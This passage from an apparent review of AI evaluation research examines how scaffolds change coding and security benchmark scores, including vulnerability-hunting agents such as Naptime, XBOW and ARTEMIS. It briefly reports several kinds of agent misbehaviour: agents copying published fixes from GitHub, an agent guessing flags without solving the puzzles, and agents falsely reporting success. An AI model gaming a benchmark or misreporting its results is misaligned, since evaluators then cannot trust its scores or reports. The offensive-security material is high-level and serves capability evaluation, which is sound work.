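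The 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task mentioned earlier was between OpenCode, the highest, and Goose, the lowest. The scaffolds had different limits, with Goose and OpenHands stopping after 40 turns and OpenCode having only a time limit. A bigger problem is that the figures imply Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, although agents normally resend their instructions and the whole conversation at every step. Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose may therefore leave repeated text out of its count. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* accepts that differences in accounting may contribute but maintains that the ratio is sound. It is safer to treat the ratio as an overestimate until someone counts tokens the same way for each scaffold.

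*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The scaffolds were mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another general coding agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

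Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in individual outcomes each factor explains. The choice of task explains 32 per cent, the model 2.7 per cent and the scaffold 0.3 per cent. Most of the remaining 65 per cent is variation between runs. This measure makes even important differences look small. If a model solves 45 per cent of tasks in one scaffold and 55 per cent in another, the scaffold explains only 1 per cent of the variation, because most of the variation is in which tasks the model solves. In this study, the scaffold's 0.3 per cent corresponds to average scores of 92.2 per cent in Pi, 94.3 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 95.2 per cent in OpenCode.

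High scores also left little room for a gap between scaffolds, as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every one. Inkling, the weakest model, scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance with 642 tasks. A small software conflict in Pi and OpenCode caused 13 correct or potentially correct runs to fail, too few to change the results much.

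Liu and Han's repeat runs give the clearest bounds on the scaffold's effect. On their 445 tasks, they ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points. Claude Opus 5.5 did not do clearly better in Claude Code, its own vendor's product, where it solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

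The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a long reply reaches the output limit, and 34 of its runs ended that way. Allowing longer replies recovered some of the lost tasks, though the improvement could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs of the hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. An evaluator can't safely assume a scaffold that suits one model will suit another.

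Liu and Han mainly found that switching between good general agents rarely matters much for familiar bug repairs, which made up most of their tasks. These experiments don't establish that scaffolds have little effect in general. The three scaffolds Liu and Han used are all competently built, and they tested no specialised agents, which could still do better. Models may also have memorised published fixes, and that would help them equally in any scaffold. Before Liu and Han blocked internet access, agents downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

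### Accuracy and price

Gundlach and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their analysis of HAL's data, scaffolds explained more of the variation in results than models did, and changing the scaffold sometimes cut the price of the same accuracy about a hundredfold. By comparison, they estimate that AI progress in general cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year.

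The results differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues measured performance for a given price. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark in each of two scaffolds, at $1 per task in one and 10 cents in the other. Dan and colleagues' analysis would show no scaffold effect, even though the second scaffold costs a tenth as much. Gundlach and colleagues first accounted for price and benchmark, then checked how much of the remaining variation the model or the scaffold explained. Stronger models usually cost more, so accounting for price may also have removed part of the difference between models.

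Gundlach and colleagues also used average scores on whole benchmarks, which smooth out the variation between individual tasks and runs (65 per cent of the total variation in Dan and colleagues' study). Their usual baseline was HAL's generalist scaffold, which almost failed on bug repair with OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this baseline and that many of HAL's "specialist" scaffolds are quite general in design. Their finding is therefore compatible with small differences in accuracy between well-built general agents.

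Liu and Han also found price differences, though much smaller than a hundredfold. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest. Such differences matter for capability when the budget is fixed and the user can test the answers. That user could run GLM-5.3-Flash three times in OpenCode for the price of one attempt in Claude Code, and keep any answer that passes. Without such a test, the cheaper scaffold mainly saves money.

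### When the context runs out

Scaffolds make a large difference when the model's context window is too small for the task. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one coding scaffold. The control kept the whole conversation and ended the run when the conversation filled the context window. The other version shortened old tool results as space ran low, reminded the model to try a different approach when it repeated a failure, and prevented some common command errors. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

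| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by managed version | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 points | 10.7 to 23.7 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 points | 0.6 to 13.0 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 points | −5.9 to 4.7 |

The managed version also solved more tasks with three other models at the smallest window. But the control often stopped early, so in the main test the managed version used about twice as many model calls and prompt tokens. The gain shows the value of being able to continue, but is weak evidence of how efficiently the agent used its budget. Lewis tested the three features only together, so their separate effects are unknown.

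The control handles a full context the same way Inspect's ReAct agent does by default, so it is a realistic baseline even if it may seem weak. An evaluator who keeps that default could miss a good deal of what a model can do on long tasks, and any competent outside builder would avoid the problem.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with four other models. Managing the context raised SWE-bench Verified scores by an average of 36 points with a 32,000-token window and by less than 3 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from overflowing the window and stopping.

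This also helps to explain why Hu and colleagues' compression lowered scores on ProgramBench. Their average prompt was about 40,000 tokens with Qwen and 70,000 with DeepSeek, while the limit was 350,000, so the compression removed useful details from runs that mostly would not have reached the limit. Avoiding this loss doesn't require a specialised scaffold, since a general one can wait until space is short before it removes anything.

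### Whether gains shrink as models improve

Bug repair provides the best evidence that stronger models need less help from their scaffolds. Hu and colleagues collected leaderboard results in which different scaffolds ran the same Claude models on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how far these scaffolds led mini-SWE-agent, which scored 52.8, 64.9 and 67.6 per cent. "Tools" is the name of one leaderboard entry.

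| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +9.6 points | +4.1 points | not listed |
| OpenHands | +13.6 points | +5.5 points | not listed |
| Tools | +10.4 points | +7.5 points | +5.6 points |

The gain is also smaller with the newer model when measured in odds. OpenHands multiplied the odds of success by 1.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 1.3 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Different teams submitted the entries and may have put different amounts of work into each model, which weakens the comparison.

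Hu and colleagues' own runs avoid that problem. They tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the same 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. If a fifth of the tasks were solved in only one scaffold, the margin of error would be about 5 points for each lead and about 7 for the change between them. The decline is plausible, but this result alone doesn't establish it.

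The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped some of the middle ones more, and beat mini-SWE-agent by only 0.6 points with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't use OpenCode's extra features and strong ones don't need them. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that gained more, used 11 times as many prompt tokens in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent, while V4-Pro used about a third fewer. OpenCode may have helped the middle models partly by keeping them working for longer.

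The trend reversed on harder tasks. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The same happened on GitTaskBench, where an agent must use existing code projects for practical jobs, although the model at which OpenCode began to help differed between the two model families. These results fit the idea of amplification, but they come from samples of 70 and 54 tasks.

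Fan and colleagues changed one component at a time. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, so differences between developers could not affect the comparison. They also included one model from Mistral. The table shows how much each component changed scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Written plan | Special tools instead of command line only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6 points | +15.0 points |
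| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 points | −3.6 points |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | −0.4 points | +23.2 points |

Within the Nemotron family, the smallest model needed the special tools and the largest did slightly better without them. Fan and colleagues found that the smallest often tried to use tools that were no longer available, which is partly a problem of habit. With the full set of tools, the Mistral model was about as good as the largest Nemotron, but it lost 23 points when it had only a command line, and a third of those runs ended before it had edited any file. On a different benchmark, built around command-line work, it did better without the special tools. How much a model needs from its scaffold therefore depends on its training and the task as well as its overall strength.

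For small models, the right scaffold can decide whether a model does anything useful. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold specialised for models small enough to run on a home computer, rather than for a kind of task. On Wang and Huang's own 18 tasks, it averaged 0.886 out of 1 across four models, against 0.631 for the best of three rival scaffolds. One rival never called a tool in 21 of its 72 runs, so the baselines were probably a poor fit for such models. An experiment on 18 new tasks provides stronger evidence. Removing most of Mingbird's automatic checks on finished work lowered the score by 0.152, and giving the model the same instructions in the prompt did not make up the difference.

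In Starace's experiment, the trend depended on question difficulty. Excluding the attempts affected by the fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on easier questions fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. This resembles Hu and colleagues' finding that scaffolds matter less for strong models on routine tasks but can still matter on difficult ones. Starace's result is less certain because the web tools differed.

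The models' reasoning settings may also explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues, Starace, and Wang and Huang all turned off the models' extended reasoning before answering. Dan and colleagues used the highest reasoning settings and found small gaps for the stronger models. A scaffold that makes the model write and check a plan may partly replace reasoning it would otherwise do itself. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning on their 45 hard tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The 11-point drop is only about five tasks, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, experiments without reasoning overstate how much scaffolds help models as people normally use them.

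These trends all concern general structure. Hu and colleagues tested their task-specific subagents with only two models, which had similar scores without them, so there is still no controlled evidence on whether specialisation helps less as models improve. Running both sets of subagents with all ten of their models, with reasoning on, would test this directly.

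## Vulnerability-hunting agents on security benchmarks

Computer security is a promising place to look for gains from specialisation. Human experts use special tools for the work, and both companies and attackers have reasons to build agents around those tools. Evaluators also particularly want to know what a determined user could get a model to do in this field.

### The tasks

Many security benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, or CTFs, which began as a competitive game for people. The designer of a puzzle hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent has to find it. *InterCode* (2023) uses 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level, and gives the agent an instruction and some files for each. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 harder puzzles from professional competitions. Grading is easy because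 a submitted flag either matches or doesn't. But every puzzle contains a flaw that the agent can reach, and real software may not.

Other benchmarks use flaws that people or automated tools have already found in real programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 of these from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which the agent must find a flaw, prove that it exists and then repair it.

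### How a vulnerability-hunting agent works

Naptime, one of the early vulnerability-hunting agents, came from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. Glazunov and Brand (2024) modelled its tools on the way a human researcher works. A code browser shows the source of any named function and every place that refers to it. A Python tool does calculations and constructs inputs. A debugger pauses the running program at a chosen point, so the model can check what the program is doing instead of guessing from the code.

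The last tool lets the model either report success or give up. When it reports success, ordinary software runs the model's input and checks whether the program crashed. Unlike the hidden tests used in code repair, this check also works outside a benchmark, at least for flaws that cause crashes.

Project Zero had hoped that a model would consider several theories about a program within one run. This proved very inefficient, so Naptime starts several independent runs and uses the automatic check to identify any that succeed.

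A general coding agent with a command line can already search code, write Python and start a debugger if one is installed. A specialised scaffold supplies the right tools in a form the model can use and makes the final check compulsory.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Naptime

In April 2024, Meta researchers published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests that included small programs for a model to break. The researchers generated most of these programs at random so that no model could have memorised them. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

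Glazunov and Brand thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. The model saw the whole program once and had to reply with only its answer, in a fixed format. It could not reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. Bhatt and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 didn't support the required format.

Project Zero first repeated two groups of Meta's tests with the original prompt, then ran the same models in Naptime. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores, out of 1.00. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to make a program write past the end of its reserved memory and reach a set result. It received half marks for getting partway. In the memory-corruption tests, it had to make the program crash.

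| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

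All the memory-corruption scores from the third row down use the better crash detection. The last column shows the results after Project Zero removed an easy way, unintended by Meta, to crash some of the programs.

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from letting the model work interactively. Twenty attempts with the original prompt scored 0.20, while a single Naptime run scored 0.71. A Naptime run had at most 16 steps, so it probably called the model no more often than the 20 attempts did, although each call included more text. The original prompt's successes were all partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 0.5 with more attempts, still below Naptime's 0.71.

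The memory-corruption gain is harder to divide among its causes. Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, with no change to the model's prompt or tools. Allowing 20 attempts with the original prompt then added 10 points, and switching to Naptime added another 34. In the reverse order, Naptime adds only 4 points and the extra attempts add 40. The tools and the attempts helped mainly in combination, so neither has a fixed share of the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern. It scored slightly lower with Naptime than with the original prompt on a single attempt, 0.26 against 0.28, but higher over 20 attempts, 0.60 against 0.35.

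The Naptime announcement reported gains from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. The two memory corruption scores come from different models, because GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.76 with Naptime, had a published score of 0.16. Both gains reflect the use of 20 attempts as well as the tools, and the memory corruption gain also reflects the better crash detection and the unintended solutions.

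Weaker models gained much less from the tools. Over 20 attempts at the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can reliably link several tool calls. This fits the idea that stronger models make better use of complex scaffolds. Part of the problem, though, was that the prompt never mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

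These figures are dated, since GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old. They still show how a test can badly underestimate a model, but they don't measure the gain from specialisation as defined here. Meta's baseline was a single reply without tools, and Project Zero did not run the same models in a plain ReAct loop with a command line. Such a loop would also have let the model reason, run the program and correct its mistakes, so it might have achieved much of Naptime's gain.

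### Palisade's plain agent

A few months later, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, got a high score on the InterCode puzzles with a much simpler agent (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*). GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 100 puzzles in the original study, and Google DeepMind had reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. EnIGMA, an agent designed for CTFs, had solved 72 of 100, which its developers credited to special tools for operating interactive programs such as debuggers.

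Palisade's agent had no such tools and solved 81 of 85 puzzles, with five attempts at each. It was a ReAct loop in which GPT-4o reasoned and acted for up to 30 turns, and o1-preview wrote a plan partway through.

Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because they depended on websites that were no longer available. If all 72 puzzles that EnIGMA solved were among the remaining 85, its success rate on those would be 85 per cent, against 95 per cent for Palisade's agent. The gap between 72 and 95 per cent exaggerates the lead, but Palisade's agent still solved at least nine more of these puzzles. The two systems also differed in more than their tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of EnIGMA's design.

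Palisade's own tests with GPT-4o are more informative. In a design based on InterCode's original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. That design allowed ten actions per attempt, showed the model only the last five, and cut each result to 500 characters. In the improved agent, where GPT-4o also wrote the plan, it solved 79 in five attempts. The improved agent could take up to 150 turns in total, compared with 100 in the earlier design, but the extra turns are unlikely to explain a difference of 36 puzzles. Much of the gain probably came from removing limits that would hurt an agent on almost any task.

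Palisade also changed one feature of its best agent at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Puzzles solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for reasoning and acting | 71 |

The extra software included common security programs and a toolkit for cryptography puzzles, so the agent was somewhat specialised. But it solved only three fewer puzzles without this software, compared with eight fewer when the scaffold went back to its original way of parsing the model's commands, which has nothing to do with security.

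The result undermines the claim that these puzzles need a specialised agent. It is weaker evidence that specialisation adds nothing, because a score of 95 per cent on a high-school-level benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Turtayev and colleagues also improved their agent over several weeks on the puzzles used for its final score. Some answers may have been in the models' training data. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, the agent got nine right, although seven of those seemed to be easy puzzles that it solved within a turn or two.

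The Naptime and Palisade studies both replaced a very restrictive test with a competent agent and found that the model could do far more. Neither compared a good specialised scaffold with a good generic one using the same model and budget, so neither shows which is better, even though Naptime may look like evidence for specialised tools and Palisade's agent like evidence against them.

### Four agents with one model

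CyberGym came closer to that comparison. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two general coding agents, OpenHands and Codex, and in two agents designed for CTFs, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent. They set limits so that each agent would cost about $2 per task on average. All four solved a similar share of the 1,507 tasks, with OpenHands solving 141, or 9.4 per cent.

At roughly equal cost, specialised agents had no clear advantage over general ones. But EnIGMA and the Cybench agent were designed for a related task, finding flags, and Wang and colleagues had to give them a flag whenever their input caused a crash so that they would recognise success. Neither was built to trace a memory error through a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The Cybench agent could also take in only 6,000 tokens at once, the setting its developers had used for puzzles. CyberGym shows that skill at building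 agents for CTFs didn't carry over to reproducing real flaws, but it doesn't show whether an agent designed for CyberGym's own tasks would do better.

OpenHands left room for a better scaffold. About 30 per cent of its runs with GPT-4.1 ended early because the model gave up or wrongly reported success. An automatic check like Naptime's would catch the false reports, and a preset message to continue could keep the model working. In other runs, the model typed out very long inputs character by character instead of generating them with a line of code, and often exceeded the output limit. A specialist would probably notice this quickly and add an instruction or a tool to prevent it.

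### Tests with newer models

Few studies run a newer model in both a specialised and a generic security scaffold, and the closest don't give both the same budget. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested general coding agents on 104 web-security puzzles published by the company XBOW. The agents used GPT-5 with a limit of $0.75 per puzzle, and each run had a new random hidden flag so that a memorised one would be useless.

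| Agent with GPT-5 | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex did clearly better than the others in a single pass, but it cost more than twice as much. Most of its lead disappears when the spending is similar. Two passes of OpenCode solved 67 puzzles between them for about $24, while one pass of Codex solved 70 for about $28.

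Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems, matching the models as closely as they could. MAPTA divides the work between three roles and requires proof that an attack works. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory and a method for searching possible lines of attack. The researchers conclude that specialised systems can raise scores and may be cheaper, but that repeated runs of a general agent can match or exceed some of the published results. They did not rerun the specialised systems, so differences in budget and test conditions may have affected the comparison.

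They say the general agents succeeded because much web-security work is programming. The agent writes a script, runs it against the target, reads the response and revises the script, which is how a coding agent already works. Adding security advice to Codex's prompt did not raise its score in either version they tried, whereas the one sentence given to Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 helped it a lot. GPT-5 may not have needed the advice, but Gemini had not been told what the task was.

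Specialised scaffolds can also lower scores. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether agents could spot 265 flaws in the code changes that had introduced them or, in a few cases, had failed to remove them. The changes came from Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects. An agent got credit only if another model judged that it had explained the flaw's cause. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in ordinary Codex, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 points more than the same model without it, on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports.

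These differences may reflect what the tools are for more than what the models can detect. Developers have to read every report, so a cautious product may be designed to leave out uncertain findings. The main score counts only the known flaws that an agent finds and doesn't penalise extra reports, so it favours scaffolds that spend more and report more over those tuned to avoid false alarms.

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a benchmark from Snyk, found a similar effect from a change of prompt. It tested Claude Code's built-in security-review command, whose instructions exclude or restrict some kinds of flaw. The command found 83 of 105 known flaws in 19 applications. With a different prompt, the agent found 93 at 63 per cent of the cost, and its reports were about as precise. It found twelve flaws only with the new prompt and two only with the old one,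 a split that would be unlikely by chance. An evaluator who chose the built-in command because it was designed for security would therefore have got a lower score at a higher cost. However, this was one extra run, and Snyk sells security-scanning software that competes with such agents.

For comparison, *SecProbe* (2026) used two general scaffolds to test agents on 353 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. GLM-5.3, the best model, passed 26.9 per cent of runs in one scaffold and 28.3 per cent in the other. The specialised review tools changed results by considerably more than this 1.4-point difference, but they were tested on different tasks, and they raised some results and lowered others.

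### The union of solved tasks

The four agents in CyberGym had similar totals but solved quite different tasks. Together they solved 18.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 277 tasks, nearly twice as many as the best agent alone. If each agent solved about as many as OpenHands did, then on average only two of the four solved each of those tasks.

A single scaffold's score can underestimate what users could achieve. An evaluator who ran only OpenHands would have reported 9.4 per cent for GPT-4.1, but a user could have got twice that by running four existing agents for about $8 per task. The user could usually have told which attempt had worked by checking for a crash, although some inputs cause a crash by triggering a different flaw.

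Repetition alone could explain why the scaffolds together solved 18.4 per cent of the tasks, so the result does not show that each scaffold brings out different abilities in the model. Wang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the same agent would solve in four runs. With a 9.4 per cent success rate, four independent runs could together solve anywhere from 9.4 to about 33 per cent of the tasks, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

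Codex solved 70 of the 104 XBOW puzzles in each of two passes, but 81 across both. The outcome changed on 22 puzzles even though the agent and model were the same, so repetition alone can make a large difference. To measure the benefit of using different scaffolds, researchers would need to count the puzzles solved across runs by different agents, then subtract the number the best agent solves across the same number of runs. Dhakal and colleagues published the result of every attempt, so anyone could compare the puzzles solved across one pass each of Codex and OpenCode with the 81 from two passes of Codex.

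Combining models also finds more flaws. In Yang and colleagues' code-review test, the best of eight models found 78.1 per cent of the flaws, and all eight together found 242 of 265, or 91 per cent. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran several models in an open-source security agent and confirmed 265 separate causes of vulnerabilities. The best pair of runs found 60.4 per cent of them, and 14.3 per cent came from only one model. These percentages depend on how many runs the researchers pooled, because the total includes only flaws that at least one run found.

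A union is also less useful when the answers can't be checked automatically. In code review, someone has to read the reports from all eight models and work out which are right. Checking a crash or a captured flag takes almost no effort, so the union realistically estimates what a user could achieve by paying for all the runs. An evaluator who can afford four runs per task should therefore report the union as well as the average, and split the runs between at least two scaffolds if a small trial finds that they solve different tasks more often than repeated runs of one scaffold do.

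## Field reports from vulnerability-hunting systems

Security benchmarks use flaws that somebody has already found or planted. Builders of vulnerability-hunting systems also test them on live websites, working networks and widely used software. Some of the strongest claims that evaluators have underestimated a model come from these tests.

### XBOW and GPT-5

The best-known claim about GPT-5 comes from XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a customer's systems. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3. Eight days later, XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled its agent's performance.

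OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of test. The first used more than 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles, and OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a harness for running commands. It scored the model on whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and GPT-5 did about as well as o3. The second used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent has to chain several steps to reach a goal. GPT-5 had 30 attempts at each and completed none of them without hints.

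De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, describe what happened when GPT-5 took over writing exploits in XBOW's platform. The platform replaces a human tester's browser and traffic-inspection software with tools that a language model can operate more easily. Its agents specialise in different classes of flaw. A coordinator decides which leads to follow and tracks what the agents have learned about the target, and validators check each exploit before the platform reports it.

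On XBOW's internal benchmarks, the pass rate rose from 55 per cent with a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models to 79 per cent with GPT-5. XBOW also used GPT-5 to repeat a recent demonstration on live targets from HackerOne, a service through which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws. The agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as before in the same time.

De Moor and Ziegler conclude that the platform brought out abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed. Their results can't establish this, because they compared different models in the same scaffold. Measuring what the platform adds to GPT-5 would have required running GPT-5 in two scaffolds on the same tasks.

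| Scaffold | Tasks | Earlier models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's harness | OpenAI's puzzles | o3 | about the same as o3 |
| A general harness | XBOW's benchmark | no published result | no published result |
| XBOW's platform | XBOW's benchmark | Sonnet and Gemini mix: 55% | 79% |

The specialisation gain for GPT-5 is 79 per cent minus the score missing from the middle row, which is what GPT-5 would get on the same tasks in a general agent. If that score were 40 per cent, the platform would add 39 points, but if it were 75 per cent, the platform would add only 4. The nearest evidence is Dhakal and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5 in Codex solved about two-thirds of the puzzles that XBOW had published. Those may not be the tasks behind XBOW's 79 per cent, so it would be wrong to subtract one score from the other. But the test does show that GPT-5 was already good at web hacking in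 a general agent.

The comparison models also differ. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, and XBOW compared it with the Sonnet and Gemini mix. De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had not done well in their platform, but give no figure. If o3 and GPT-5 were level in OpenAI's harness and far apart in XBOW's, that would suggest an interaction, meaning that the platform suits one model better than the other. The size of the interaction would be

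I = [S(GPT-5, XBOW) − S(o3, XBOW)] − [S(GPT-5, generic) − S(o3, generic)]

with all four scores from the same tasks and budget. Rearranging the terms shows that I is the specialisation gain for GPT-5 minus the specialisation gain for o3. A large value could therefore mean that the platform helps GPT-5 a great deal, or that it barely affects GPT-5 and makes o3 worse.

The second possibility is realistic. De Moor and Ziegler say that early reasoning models did worse on their platform than other models. DeepSeek R1 once reasoned for many minutes before sending a single request to the website, then wrote an elaborate exploit that got every address on the site wrong. GPT-5 explores more readily and writes long, correct sequences of commands that look for a weakness and then try to exploit it. These skills explain well why GPT-5 beat earlier models, but they should help in any scaffold with a command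 line.

The choice of tasks could explain the rest. OpenAI's puzzles included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, while XBOW tests web applications. GPT-5 may have improved more at web hacking than at the other skills.

OpenAI's own tests may also have underestimated GPT-5 for reasons that have little to do with specialisation. A smaller version of the model did better on the cyber ranges, completing one twice without hints. OpenAI thinks this was probably because the larger model usually ended its runs sooner. The general agents on MLE-bench also ended their runs too soon. Pattern Labs, an outside company that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, did find an improvement over o3. GPT-5 solved 17 of the company's 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of 4 hard ones.

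OpenAI had warned that its puzzle scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. De Moor and Ziegler quote this warning and say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5 fell short of its threshold for "High" cyber risk, and XBOW did not test the model against that threshold. A higher score on web applications makes the puzzle results less reassuring but does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

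XBOW has a commercial interest in the claim that models need its platform. In the blog post *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* (strayvoltage, 2025), a sceptical professional web tester describes trying GPT-5 in Strix, another security agent. The tester spent two and a half days and $7.89 running it against deliberately vulnerable applications. Strix found one flaw, and only after the tester had pointed it to the exact input to attack. The tester suspects that companies with large investments to justify overstate their agents' results and independence from human staff.

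That experiment is also weak evidence. The tester calls it unscientific, admits a bias against AI and gave up on runs that seemed stuck for 40 minutes. At most, it suggests that a scaffold designed for security can still get little out of a capable model.

*GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 missed 75 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5 on XBOW's benchmark. GPT-5.5 also did better without access to an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it. This is evidence of a large improvement in the model. Ford is surely right that a complete security product needs much more than a model, but, as with XBOW's earlier results, he gives no score for the model outside the company's platform.

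### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares one model in several scaffolds on the same live target, which XBOW's report does not do. The target was a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals each received $2,000 to test it for at least ten hours, and the agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals.

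Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, for this kind of work. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and hands jobs to subagents, writing new expert instructions for each one. Several subagents can work at once. A separate module checks that a finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it. When the context fills up, ARTEMIS summarises its progress and starts a new session.

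Each valid finding earned points for severity and technical complexity. GPT-5 produced results in three scaffolds: ARTEMIS, Codex and CyAgent (the agent that came with Cybench).

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Running time | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 10 hours counted | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex | under 20 minutes | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
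| CyAgent | under 2 hours | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

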